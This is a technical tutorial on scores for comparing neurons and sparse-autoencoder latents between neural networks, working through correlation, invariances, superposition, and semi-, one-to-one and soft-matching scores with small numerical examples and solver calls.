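# Matching scores and similarity measures for comparing neurons and learned latents between neural networks

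## What is compared: neurons, learned latents and shared inputs

Representational similarity measures score how alike the internal activity of two neural networks is when both process the same inputs. A neural network is a stack of layers that each turn one list of numbers into another. A neuron is one position in such a list, and its activation is the number at that position. Machine-learning researchers use the scores to test whether two training runs arrive at the same internal solution, or how width, training data and objective change it. Neuroscientists use them to compare networks with brain recordings. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes these measures from functional ones, which compare only outputs. Neither kind can replace the other, since two networks can give the same outputs through dissimilar representations.

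Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four copies of an image classifier from different random starting weights. The copies' accuracies ranged only from 58.65% to 58.84%, but this left open whether they had learned the same thing internally, which could mean any of three things. Each neuron in one copy might have a counterpart in another. The copies might arrange the images in the same pattern without any neuron having a counterpart. Or they might pick out the same properties of an image by quite different means. The literature uses the word "alignment" for all three.

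### The response matrix

Suppose two networks, a and b, with two neurons each, see the same four pictures.

| Input | a1 | a2 | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red disc | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| red square | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| blue disc | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| blue square | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The columns a1 and a2 make up network a's response matrix $Y_a$, and b1 and b2 make up $Y_b$. In general, a response matrix has $M$ rows, one per input, and $N$ columns, one per unit. The two matrices must have the same inputs in the same order, but they can have different numbers of columns.

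A row is a point in activity space, the $N$-dimensional space with one axis per unit. For example, the red disc is at (3, 2) in network a. A column is one neuron's responses to all the inputs. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) starts from columns. It treats a neuron as its responses over a finite dataset, because nobody can record its response to every possible input. Every score therefore depends on the choice of inputs. If the sample had only the red disc and the blue square, a1 and a2 would rise and fall together, and no score could distinguish a disc neuron from a red neuron.

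Researchers must also decide what counts as one input, and two published scores for the same pair of networks may differ only because of this choice. A convolutional layer applies the same detector (a channel) at every position of an image. Li and colleagues treat each channel as a unit and each position as a separate sample. Raghu and colleagues do the same when comparing the same layer across two runs. When they compare different layers, whose positions do not correspond, they count every channel at every position as a separate unit. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, keep only the center position, which gives one sample per image. In a language model, the natural sample is a token, the word or word fragment the model processes at one step.

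### Correlation, centering and unit length

The Pearson correlation of two columns $u$ and $v$ measures how closely they rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1:

$$r(u,v)=\frac{\sum_m (u_m-\bar u)(v_m-\bar v)}{\sqrt{\sum_m (u_m-\bar u)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_m (v_m-\bar v)^2}}$$

Here $\bar u$ and $\bar v$ are the column means. Columns a1 and b1 both have mean 2, and subtracting it (centering) leaves (1, −1, 1, −1) and (2, 0, 0, −2). The lengths of the centered columns (the square roots of their summed squares) are 2 and 2.83. Multiplying them entry by entry and summing gives 4, and 4 / (2 × 2.83) is about 0.71.

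If one first centers every column and divides it by its length, the correlation is just the dot product, the sum of entrywise products. All the correlations between two networks then come from a single multiplication, $C = Y_a^\top Y_b$, the cross-correlation matrix, with a row for each unit of a and a column for each unit of b. In the example

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}0.71 & -0.71\\ 0.71 & 0.71\end{pmatrix}$$

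so no neuron of either network has a twin in the other.

Li and colleagues chose correlation because it does not depend on how large a unit's activations are. Correlation can miss nonlinear relationships, so they repeated their matching with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Seven of the eight best-matched pairs in the first layer stayed the same, so correlation seems adequate, at least for this architecture.

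Scaling each column affects some scores because it gives weakly active neurons the same weight as strongly active ones, which changes the distances between inputs. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) only center the columns. In *Soft Matching Distance*, Khosla and Williams (2023) scale each column for their correlation scores, but divide the whole matrix by one number for distances.

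### Reordering, rotating and remixing the units

Nobody expects two networks to have identical response matrices, so a score has to be unaffected by some differences between them. We can describe these differences as matrices that multiply $Y$ on the right, which act on the units and not on the inputs.

A permutation reorders the columns. With two units, the matrix $\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$ swaps a1 and a2. Almost every score ignores this reordering because, as Li and colleagues note, shuffling a layer's neurons and rearranging the outgoing weights to match gives an equivalent network.

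A rotation turns activity space around its origin. Its matrix $Q$ satisfies $Q^\top Q = I$, as do the matrices for reflections and permutations. All matrices that satisfy this condition are called orthogonal. Rotating the centered columns of network a by 45 degrees produces $(a_1+a_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(a_2-a_1)/\sqrt2$, and multiplying these by $\sqrt2$ gives the centered columns of network b. Both neurons change, the first from a disc detector to a mixture of disc and red, but the relative distances between the four pictures stay the same. In network a, the red disc is 2 from the red square and 2.83 from the blue square. In network b, these distances are 2.83 and 4, both larger by a factor of $\sqrt2$.

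An invertible linear map is any linear remixing that can be undone. For example, if we keep a1 and replace a2 with a1 + a2, we can still recover a2 by subtraction, so no information is lost, but the distances change. The red disc was originally 2 from both the red square and the blue disc. After the remixing, it is 2.83 from the red square and still 2 from the blue disc.

A score $s$ is invariant to one of these kinds of transformation if $s(Y_aT, Y_bT') = s(Y_a, Y_b)$ for every $T$ and $T'$ of that kind. Every permutation matrix is orthogonal and every orthogonal matrix is invertible, so a score that is invariant to invertible transformations is also invariant to orthogonal ones, and therefore to permutations. The reverse may not hold. For example, a rotation may change a score that is invariant to permutations.

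Researchers disagree about how much a similarity score should ignore. Raghu and colleagues favor ignoring all invertible maps, since the next layer's weights can undo any of them without changing the network's function. Kornblith and colleagues object that such a score fails when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs. In the four-picture example, a centered column of four numbers has only three degrees of freedom, so an invertible map can turn any layer with three linearly independent neurons into any other, and all such layers count as identical under the score. Kornblith and colleagues add that training is sensitive to the scale of different directions, and they settle on ignoring rotations and overall scaling.

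Some researchers object to treating rotated versions of a layer as equivalent. In most layers, an activation function acts on each neuron separately; the ReLU, for example, replaces negative values with zero. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue in *Toy Models of Superposition* that this makes the neuron axes a "privileged basis", so features are more likely to line up with neurons, though this isn't guaranteed. Word embeddings and the residual stream of a transformer (the running sum to which its layers add their outputs) have no such basis, so it makes little sense to ask whether their individual coordinates match.

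### Features, and neurons that respond to several of them

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, whether or not it does so with a single neuron. Disc and red are features in the example. This definition is loose, but the field has no better one. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions: any function of the input, a property that humans can understand, or a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They lean toward the last, but admit that it is slightly circular.

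The usual working model is linear. Let $Z$ be a table with one row per input and one column per feature, $F$ columns in all, holding the strength of each feature in each input. Then

$$Y = ZA$$

where the mixing matrix $A$ has $F$ rows and $N$ columns and specifies how strongly each feature drives each neuron. With $Z$ holding 1 for a disc or for red and 0 otherwise, and up to constants that centering removes, the two example networks have

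$$A_a=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_b=\begin{pmatrix}2&-2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The top row belongs to disc and the bottom row to red. Both networks have the same $Z$. Neuron b1 responds to both features, so it is polysemantic, meaning that it has several apparently unrelated triggers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron in a language model that may fire for city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names.

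Network b has polysemantic neurons with only as many features as neurons. Superposition is the more drastic case in which $F$ exceeds $N$. A neuron for each feature is then out of the question by simple counting, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out. Add a third feature, stripes, to a two-neuron network, and let it drive both neurons with weight 0.71:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\0.71&0.71\end{pmatrix}$$

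A plain red disc and a blue square with stripes of strength 1.41 both produce the activity (1, 1), so the activity alone doesn't show which input produced it. But if disc and red rarely occur together, (1, 1) almost always means stripes, and the ambiguity causes few errors. This is why superposition is associated with sparsity, which means that only a few features are active on any one input.

Elhage and colleagues observed the trade-off in tiny networks trained on synthetic data. They gave a model five features of unequal importance and two dimensions to store them in. When the features were dense, the model stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. The researchers said it was very unclear how far the result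 carries over to real networks.

### How a sparse autoencoder computes its latents

If neurons are mixtures, one would like to compare the features instead. $Z$ is unknown in a real network, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a way of estimating it. It is a second, small network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use a version named TopK. Write one row of $Y$ as a column vector $x$. Then

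$$\hat z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{enc}(x-b_{pre})\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{dec}\,\hat z+b_{pre}$$

The encoder subtracts an offset from the activation $x$, then takes the dot product of the result with each row of $W_{enc}$. Each row corresponds to one latent, and there are usually far more latents than neurons. TopK keeps the $k$ largest results and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then computes $\hat x$, its reconstruction of the activation, as a weighted sum of the columns of $W_{dec}$. These columns are directions in activity space, and *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the set of them as a learned dictionary. Training adjusts the weights and offset to make the squared error $\|x-\hat x\|^2$ small.

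Suppose an SAE trained on the stripes network has learned the three rows of $A$ and uses them as both encoder rows and decoder columns, with no offset and $k = 1$. For the activity (0.9, 1.1), the encoder gives 0.9, 1.1 and 1.41. TopK keeps only 1.41, and the decoder returns (1, 1), close to the original. The code for this input is "stripes, 1.41", which is wrong if a red disc caused the activity. An SAE relies on the same assumption of sparsity as the network it describes.

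Older SAEs used a ReLU and a penalty on the total size of the latent activations, which pushed every active latent toward zero. TopK sets the number of active latents directly. Gao and colleagues' published code also applies a ReLU after TopK so that no latent is negative, though they found that this made no visible difference to training.

Running all $M$ inputs through the encoder gives another response matrix, with latents for columns. Any score that can be computed for neurons can also be computed for latents, so "unit" here covers both. A dead latent never activates, so its column is all zeros and its correlation with anything is undefined (zero divided by zero). Gao and colleagues found up to 90% of latents dead without countermeasures, and 7% with them in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents. Longon and colleagues delete dead latents' columns before scoring, though the remaining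 latents are still only candidate features.

### Same units, same geometry or same features?

How similar the example networks are depends on the kind of similarity. Network c is the remix from above, with neurons a1 and a1 + a2.

| Pair | Same units? | Same geometry? | Same features? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, and a with its neurons swapped | yes | yes | yes |
| a and b | no | yes, up to overall size | yes |
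| a and c | one of two | no | yes |

Khosla and Williams describe the dispute between the first two columns as one between "tuning matters" and "geometry is all you need", where tuning is a neuron's pattern of responses. The last column concerns a separate issue. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, separate what a system represents ($Z$) from how it encodes it ($A$), and point out that the standard linear scores mix the two when applied to raw neurons. A score can therefore work as designed and still mislead someone who wants to know about shared features.

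The distinctions may matter less in some networks than in others. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) call two networks weakly aligned at a layer if an invertible linear map plus a shift carries one's activity onto the other's, and strongly aligned if individual units match up to order and scale. They prove that exact weak alignment at two adjacent layers forces a match for every unit that the task uses. In a ReLU network, those are the units that the inputs push across zero and that the next layer gives some weight. These units must match because a ReLU leaves a kink in the next layer's activity that no linear map can remove. If the task is hard enough and the network is no larger than it needs to be, the choice of score would then hardly matter. The premise is demanding, and Yamins and Nayebi grant that real representations are almost never exactly equivalent in this way,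 but they also offer an approximate version.

The choice of score still matters in trained vision models. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, tested how well each score separates families of models that differ in architecture or training method, using 35 models. Scores of geometry and of single-unit tuning separated the families better than linear regression, which allows the most flexible mapping. A score that separates families poorly might still be the right one for finding what they share.

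### One notation

The papers differ in how they orient the response matrix and in their notation. Here, rows are inputs and columns are units, as in Longon and colleagues.

| Work | Layout | Inputs | Units | Mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention here | inputs × units | $M$ | $N$ | $Y = ZA$ |
| Longon and colleagues | inputs × units | $M$ | $N$ | $Y = ZA$ |
| Khosla and Williams | inputs × units | $M$ | $N$ | none |
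| Kornblith and colleagues | inputs × units | $n$ | $p$ | none |
| Klabunde and colleagues | inputs × units | $N$ | $D$ | none |
| Raghu and colleagues | units × inputs in effect | $m$ | $m_1$, $m_2$ | none |
| Liu and colleagues | units × inputs | $d$ | $m$ | $Y = AZ$ |

In the transposed layout, a rotation of the units multiplies from the left. Multiplying an inputs-by-units matrix from the left would mix the pictures with each other, and the software will raise no error if $M$ equals $N$. The letter $G$ can also cause confusion because papers define it differently. Longon and colleagues use it for $A_a^\top A_b$, a units-by-units table that equals the cross-correlation matrix $C$ when $Z^\top Z = I$ and the columns of $Y_a$ and $Y_b$ are centered and have unit length. Liu and colleagues use it for a features-by-features table for a single network, which is $AA^\top$ in the layout used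 here.

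## Pairing units: best partner, one-to-one and soft matching

Four scores compare two networks unit by unit. All of them average entries of the cross-correlation matrix $C$, and they differ in which pairings they allow. For the two-neuron networks a and b above, all four scores come to 0.71. They give different results for a network u with two units and a network v with three, if the correlations are these:

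| | v1 | v2 | v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| u2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Columns are centered and have unit length throughout, except where the text says otherwise.

### Semi-matching: each unit takes its best partner

In semi-matching, each unit of one network takes the unit of the other that correlates with it most strongly, and several units may take the same partner. The score is the average of these best correlations:

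$$s_{\text{semi}}(a\to b)=\frac{1}{N_a}\sum_{i=1}^{N_a}\max_{j} C_{ij}$$

Going from u to v, u1 and u2 both have v1 as their best match, and the score is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85. Going from v to u, the best correlations are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and the score is their mean, 0.67. The 0.85 measures how well v covers u, and the 0.67 measures how well u covers v. A semi-matching score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing its direction.

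Li and colleagues took the method and its name from graph theory, and Khosla and Williams later wrote it as the formula above. Li and colleagues compared the first layers of two of their image classifiers and found best-partner correlations from nearly 1 down to about 0.3. They concluded that some filters are common to both networks while others are rare and not always learned. A low correlation shows that no single unit in the other network closely matches the filter, but several units together might.

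Taking a maximum over many candidates also picks up correlations that are high only by chance. To limit this, Longon and colleagues choose the partners on one set of inputs and compute the correlations on another.

A stricter rule keeps a pair only if each unit is the other's best partner. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses this rule to find units shared by several models, called "Rosetta Neurons". In the example, only u1 and v1 are kept, because u2's best partner is also v1, but v1's best partner is u1. A looser version requires only that each unit be among the other's $k$ best partners. The rule produces a list of trustworthy pairs, not a score for the whole layer. The remaining pair has a correlation of 0.9, but three of the five units are left out, so the share of units kept matters as much as their average correlation.

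### One-to-one matching, and what to do with unequal sizes

If the networks have the same number of units $N$, one can require every unit to have a partner of its own. Let $\pi$ be a reordering of the units of b, so that unit $i$ of a goes with unit $\pi(i)$ of b. The one-to-one score is the best average over all reorderings:

$$s_{\text{1-1}}(a,b)=\frac{1}{N}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C_{i,\pi(i)}$$

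This can never exceed the semi-matching score, as Li and colleagues point out, because semi-matching maximizes the same sum without the restriction.

In the first layer, one-to-one matching and semi-matching gave most units the same partner, but where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often much worse. Li and colleagues hypothesize that the networks may devote different numbers of units to the same job. Suppose one network uses six filters to cover a subspace of human faces and the other uses five. One-to-one matching can give five of the six good partners, but it must pair the sixth with a leftover filter, perhaps one that has nothing to do with faces. If the good pairs correlate at 0.9 and the leftover pair at 0, the one-to-one average for these six is 0.75, while semi-matching might still give 0.9. A large gap between the two scores could also have other causes.

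Both methods gave the same picture across layers. Average correlations were highest in the first convolutional layer and lowest in the fourth.

The one-to-one score doesn't exist when the networks differ in size. Rectangular assignment is the simplest repair. Every unit of the smaller network gets a partner of its own, and the surplus units of the larger network get none:

$$s_{\text{rect}}(a,b)=\frac{1}{N_a}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{N_a} C_{i,\pi(i)},\qquad N_a\le N_b$$

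where $\pi$ now picks $N_a$ different units of b. For u and v, the best choice is u1 with v2 and u2 with v1, for an average of (0.8 + 0.8)/2 = 0.80. Taking the largest correlation first and then the largest that remains would have paired u1 with v1 and u2 with v3, for an average of only 0.60. An exact solver is therefore necessary even for small problems.

Unit v3 does not affect the score, which would still be 0.80 if v3 were pure noise or if there were a thousand more units like it.

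### Soft matching: every unit counts, and weight can split

Soft matching, which Khosla and Williams introduced for networks of unequal size, counts every unit of both networks. It replaces the list of pairs with a table $P$ of weights, where $P_{ij}$ is the share of the total that links unit $i$ of a to unit $j$ of b. The table has to satisfy three conditions:

$$P_{ij}\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{j}P_{ij}=\frac{1}{N_a}\ \text{ for every } i,\qquad \sum_{i}P_{ij}=\frac{1}{N_b}\ \text{ for every } j$$

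Each row adds up to $1/N_a$ and each column to $1/N_b$, so all the weights together add up to 1. Among the tables that meet these conditions, soft matching takes the one with the highest weighted average correlation:

$$s_{\text{soft}}(a,b)=\max_{P}\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,C_{ij}$$

This is a linear program: the quantity to maximize and the constraints are all linear in the unknowns $P_{ij}$. It belongs to a well-studied family of problems called optimal transport, where the goal is to find the cheapest way to move material from one set of places to another. Khosla and Williams explain it by treating units as warehouses. There are $N_a$ sending warehouses, each holding $1/N_a$ of the material, and $N_b$ receiving warehouses, each with room for $1/N_b$. Shipping between two warehouses costs little if the units they represent have similar responses. A sender may split its stock among several receivers,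 but it has to ship everything, and every receiver has to end up full. *Numerical Methods for Large-Scale Optimal Transport* (2022) traces the idea of splitting to the mathematician Leonid Kantorovich, who introduced it because it turns the problem into a linear program.

For u and v, it's easiest to cut the material into six equal parcels. Units u1 and u2 have three parcels each, and v1, v2 and v3 need two each. Begin by pretending that u2 supplies everything. The six parcels then have a total correlation of 2 × (0.8 + 0.2 + 0.3) = 2.6. Three of them really have to come from u1, and switching a parcel from u2 to u1 changes the total by the difference between the two rows of $C$. That is +0.1 for a parcel to v1, +0.6 for one to v2 and −0.2 for one to v3. The best three switches are both parcels to v2 and one parcel to v1, which add 1.3. The total is 3.9, and dividing by six gives a score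 of 0.65. The plan is

| | v1 | v2 | v3 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 |
| u2 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Column sum | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

Most of u1's weight goes to v2, even though v1 is its best partner. This is because u1 matches v2 almost as well, and u2 would match v2 very poorly.

| Score | Value for u and v |
|---|---|
| Semi-matching, u to v | 0.85 |
| Rectangular assignment | 0.80 |
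| Semi-matching, v to u | 0.67 |
| Soft matching | 0.65 |

Soft matching gives the lowest score here, and in general its score can't exceed any of the others. A unit scores highest when it sends all its weight to its best partner, so both semi-matching scores are upper bounds. Every soft-matching plan is a weighted average of pairings that rectangular assignment allows, so its score can't exceed the best of those pairings. If soft matching scores higher than semi-matching on the same inputs, there is a bug.

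We can also read the plan as a one-to-one matching between copies of the units. Three copies each of u1 and u2, and two copies each of v1, v2 and v3, give six units on each side, and the best one-to-one matching of these copies again scores 0.65. Duplicating every unit of a network the same number of times therefore doesn't change its soft-matching score with any other network.

### Why equal sizes give back a one-to-one matching

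When both networks have $N$ units, soft matching still allows splitting, but nothing is gained by it. Two units against two show why. The row and column conditions leave a single free number $t$ between 0 and 1:

$$P=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1-t&t\\t&1-t\end{pmatrix},\qquad \sum_{i,j}P_{ij}C_{ij}=\frac{1-t}{2}(C_{11}+C_{22})+\frac{t}{2}(C_{12}+C_{21})$$

The right-hand side is linear in $t$, so it reaches its maximum at $t=0$ or $t=1$. At $t=0$, each unit is paired with the unit of the same number, and at $t=1$, the partners are swapped.

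The argument for larger $N$ works by removing splits one at a time, and *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) uses it in its proof of the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem. Multiplying $P$ by $N$ makes every row and column sum to 1. If some entry is a fraction, its row must contain another fraction, that entry's column must contain another, and so on until the path closes into a loop. Alternately raising and lowering the entries around the loop by a small amount keeps the row and column sums the same and changes the score in proportion to that amount. Either this change or its reverse therefore doesn't reduce the score, and it can be continued until an entry reaches 0. Repeating this until no fractions remain gives a permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere.

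When the two sets have the same number of units, the soft-matching score therefore equals the one-to-one score. *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) calls the relaxation "tight" in this case. The theorem guarantees only that at least one optimal plan is a permutation. If two permutations tie for best, any weighted average of them is also optimal, so the reported pairing may depend on the solver even though the score doesn't.

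For unequal sizes, the same loop argument shows that a plan needs at most $N_a+N_b-1$ nonzero weights, which is four in the example above. Layers of 4,096 and 1,000 units have about 4.1 million possible pairs, but a plan needs at most 5,095 of them. A reader can therefore usually go through a soft-matching plan unit by unit, much like a list of pairs.

### From score to distance

The soft-matching distance replaces the correlation with the squared distance between two columns, and minimizes instead of maximizing. Write $x_i$ for a column of $Y_a$ and $y_j$ for a column of $Y_b$:

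$$d_{\text{soft}}(a,b)^2=\min_{P}\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,\|x_i-y_j\|^2$$

Expanding the square for columns of unit length gives

$$\|x_i-y_j\|^2=\|x_i\|^2+\|y_j\|^2-2\,x_i^\top y_j=2-2C_{ij}$$

The weights add up to 1, so the constant 2 comes out of the sum:

$$d_{\text{soft}}^2=\min_P\Big(2-2\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}C_{ij}\Big)=2-2\,s_{\text{soft}}$$

The same plan minimizes the distance and maximizes the weighted sum of correlations. For u and v, the squared distance is 2 − 2 × 0.65 = 0.70. Khosla and Williams prove a slightly more general result, which allows the columns to have different lengths. The first two terms of the expansion still add up to a constant because the row and column sums of $P$ are fixed, so the plan that minimizes the distance also maximizes the weighted sum of the dot products, though these are no longer correlations.

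For equal sizes, one can instead measure the distance between the whole matrices after the best reordering:

$$d_{\text{1-1}}(a,b)=\min_{\Pi}\|Y_a-Y_b\Pi\|_F$$

where $\Pi$ is a permutation matrix and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Klabunde and colleagues list this as permutation Procrustes. It equals $\sqrt N\,d_{\text{soft}}$, so it grows with the width of the layer even if the typical pair is equally far apart.

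Each unit can be represented as a point in a space with one axis per input. A network is then a cloud of $N$ points, each with mass $1/N$, and $d_{\text{soft}}$ is the 2-Wasserstein distance between two such clouds. This is the square root of the minimum average squared distance that mass must move to turn one cloud into the other. Symmetry and the triangle inequality follow from known results about Wasserstein distances.

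Column scaling affects the distance more than the score. Dividing each matrix by its Frobenius norm, so that $\|Y\|_F=1$, makes the columns of a wider layer shorter. A layer and a copy of it with every unit duplicated are then a small distance apart, because each column of the copy is shorter by a factor of $\sqrt2$. Scaling each column to unit length instead makes this distance zero.

Papers also report the result in several forms. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) writes the distance without the square root and allows correlation distance ($1-C_{ij}$) as the cost. Different papers might therefore report 0.65, 0.35, 0.70 or 0.84 for u and v from the same plan.

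Wu and colleagues find the same kind of plan but use it to build a blended counterpart for each unit of the target network, then average the correlations between the target units and their blends. In the example, the blend for v1 is an equal mixture of u1 and u2. If u1 and u2 correlate with each other at 0.6, the blend correlates with v1 at 0.95, more than either unit does alone, and the average over v1, v2 and v3 is 0.68 instead of 0.65. The two scores are equal when the plan doesn't split any unit. Otherwise, the blended score is higher and can depend on which network is the target.

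Similar names can also refer to different measures. The "Soft Correlation Match" in *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 24 similarity measures, is Li and colleagues' semi-matching, not the soft matching of Khosla and Williams.

### Wide layers, symmetry and the triangle inequality

Khosla and Williams built a small example to show how semi-matching can go wrong. Networks X and Y have three units each, and no unit of X has anything in common with any unit of Y. Network Z consists of all six of these units.

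| Pair | Semi-matching, from the first network to the second | Soft matching |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 0 | 0 |
| X and Z | 1 | 0.5 |
| Y and Z | 1 | 0.5 |

Semi-matching and rectangular assignment both give Z a perfect score with X and with Y, so someone who saw only these scores might conclude that X and Y are alike. Under soft matching, each unit of X has a weight of 1/3, but its copy in Z can receive only 1/6. The other half must go to units from Y, which have a correlation of 0 with the X unit, so the score is 0.5.

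These values depend on whether the columns are centered. Khosla and Williams scale the responses in this example to unit length but don't center them. Suppose there are six inputs and each of the six units responds to a different one. The uncentered dot products between different units are 0, but the Pearson correlations are −0.2. With Pearson correlations, soft matching gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.4 for X and Z, and −0.2 for X and Y.

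Adding units to network b can never lower the semi-matching score from a to b, because an extra unit either becomes a better partner for some unit in a or goes unused. The same holds for rectangular assignment, and in both cases a wide layer looks similar to almost anything. Even random units can raise the score, since the best of 10,000 chance correlations is usually higher than the best of 100. The semi-matching score should therefore rise with layer width even if the features don't change.

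The semi-matching score of 1 from X to Z is still useful, because every unit of X has a perfect counterpart in Z, and a researcher may want to know whether a large network contains everything in a small one. Reporting the score from Z to X as well shows that the match is only partial in that direction. Three of Z's units have a best correlation of 1 and three have 0, so the score is 0.5. Together, the two scores show that Z contains X along with other units. The soft-matching score of 0.5 alone doesn't show this, because it could also come from two networks that share half their units.

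Soft matching can give a score below 1 even when two networks have the same features, because the score also depends on how many units each network devotes to a feature. Suppose one network has one disc unit and one red unit, another has three disc units and one red unit, and disc and red are uncorrelated. Semi-matching gives 1 in both directions. Soft matching gives 0.75, because disc units hold 3/4 of the weight in the larger network but only 1/2 in the smaller one, so the remaining 1/4 has to be matched with the smaller network's red unit. Whether this is a fault depends on whether the researcher regards the allocation of units as part of the representation. Partial soft matching, which lets a chosen share of the weight stay unmatched, removes some of this forced pairing.

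Soft matching is symmetric because transposing the table $P$ gives a valid plan for the opposite direction with the same total. Semi-matching isn't symmetric, as the two values for u and v showed. Rectangular assignment is defined only from the smaller network to the larger. Always putting the smaller network first means the result doesn't depend on the order in which the networks are named, but it doesn't remove the advantage of width.

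The triangle inequality holds for the soft-matching distance:

$$d_{\text{soft}}(X,Y)\le d_{\text{soft}}(X,Z)+d_{\text{soft}}(Z,Y)$$

It rules out the false inference in the example. With unit-length columns, X and Y are each at distance 1 from Z and $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ from each other, which is less than 1 + 1. Converting the semi-matching scores with the formula $\sqrt{2-2s}$ would put X and Y at distance 0 from Z but 1.41 from each other, which is impossible for real points. This matters for methods that treat networks as points separated by the measured distances, such as clustering a collection of networks.

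The guarantee is weaker than it may sound. If X and Y each have a soft-matching score of $s$ with Z, combining the inequality with $d^2=2-2s$ gives

$$s_{\text{soft}}(X,Y)\ge 4s-3$$

If two networks both score 0.9 with a third, they must score at least 0.6 with each other. If they both score 0.75 with the third, the guaranteed minimum is 0. The triangle inequality holds for the distance but not for $1-s$. For example, suppose three networks have one unit each, with columns pointing at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. Neighbors have $1-s=0.5$, but the outer two have $1-s=1.5$, which is more than 0.5 + 0.5.

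### Negative correlations

The soft-matching score can be negative when it uses Pearson correlations, although Khosla and Williams describe it as normalized between zero and one. For example, if each network has a single unit and one unit's activations are the negative of the other's, the only possible plan pairs them, and the score is −1. The range they give is correct if all the dot products are nonnegative, as in their uncentered example.

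The score is never below the average of all the entries of $C$, because spreading the weight evenly over all pairs is always a valid plan. In large layers, this average is often near zero, so clearly negative scores are probably rare. A single unit with its sign reversed can still lower the score, which matters more in practice.

Two uncorrelated units a1 and a2 make this visible. Turning the activity space by 90 degrees produces a network with the units b1 = a2 and b2 = −a1, and

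$$C=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Pairing a1 with b1 and a2 with b2 gives an average of 0, and so does pairing a1 with b2 and a2 with b1, since (−1 + 1)/2 = 0. The soft-matching score is therefore 0, even though each unit has an exact counterpart up to sign. Semi-matching gives 0.5, the average of the highest value for a1 (0, with b1) and the highest value for a2 (1, also with b1). Replacing every entry of $C$ with its absolute value before matching gives 1 for both scores.

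Longon and colleagues' formula for the one-to-one score uses signed correlations, so sign flips can lower the score. In the example, b differs from a only by a swap and one sign flip, and it scores 0. They state that the score equals 1 exactly when the two mixing matrices agree up to reordering and sign flips, but for sign flips this holds only if one takes the absolute values of the correlations.

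Whether the sign of a correlation should count depends on the kind of unit. After a ReLU, flipping a neuron's sign changes what it does, unlike reordering the neurons. A neuron that is active only for discs does a different job from one that is silent for discs. The same is true of sparse autoencoder latents that can't be negative, so signed correlations seem the better default for both. Absolute values make more sense for coordinates with an arbitrary sign, such as principal components. Using them lets each unit flip sign before matching, and the corresponding distance still satisfies the triangle inequality.

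The correlations have to be made absolute before the solver runs. In the 90-degree example, all plans tie at 0 under signed correlations, so taking absolute values along the chosen plan afterwards could give 0 or 1, depending on how the solver broke the tie.

All four scores stay the same when the units are reordered. Because they use correlations, they also stay the same when a single unit's activations are shifted or multiplied by a positive constant. Rotations can change all four scores, so Khosla and Williams test whether a network's individual units matter by rotating its activations step by step.

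### Solvers and running cost

Computing $C$ takes about $M N_a N_b$ multiplications. Semi-matching needs only one more pass through the table to find the maximum of each row. The other scores need a solver, and free Python libraries include exact solvers. In the calls below, `C` is a NumPy array.

| Score | Call | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-matching, a to b | `C.max(axis=1)` | average the result |
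| One-to-one or rectangular | `linear_sum_assignment(C, maximize=True)` | average the chosen entries of `C` |
| Soft matching | `P = ot.emd([], [], 1 - C)` | `(P * C).sum()` |

`linear_sum_assignment` comes from SciPy, a library for scientific computing, and `ot.emd` comes from PythonOT, a library for optimal transport. Both minimize cost by default, so passing `C` to `linear_sum_assignment` without `maximize=True`, or to `ot.emd` without subtracting it from 1, would return the worst possible matching without raising an error.

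Li and colleagues name the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm for their one-to-one matching. In its standard form, this algorithm pairs as many units as possible but ignores how strongly they correlate, so a replication should use an assignment solver instead. SciPy's solver is listed as the Hungarian algorithm in older documentation and as a modified Jonker–Volgenant algorithm in the documentation for version 1.8.0. Both are exact, so the version doesn't affect the score. The solver also handles rectangular assignment, since it accepts tables with unequal numbers of rows and columns.

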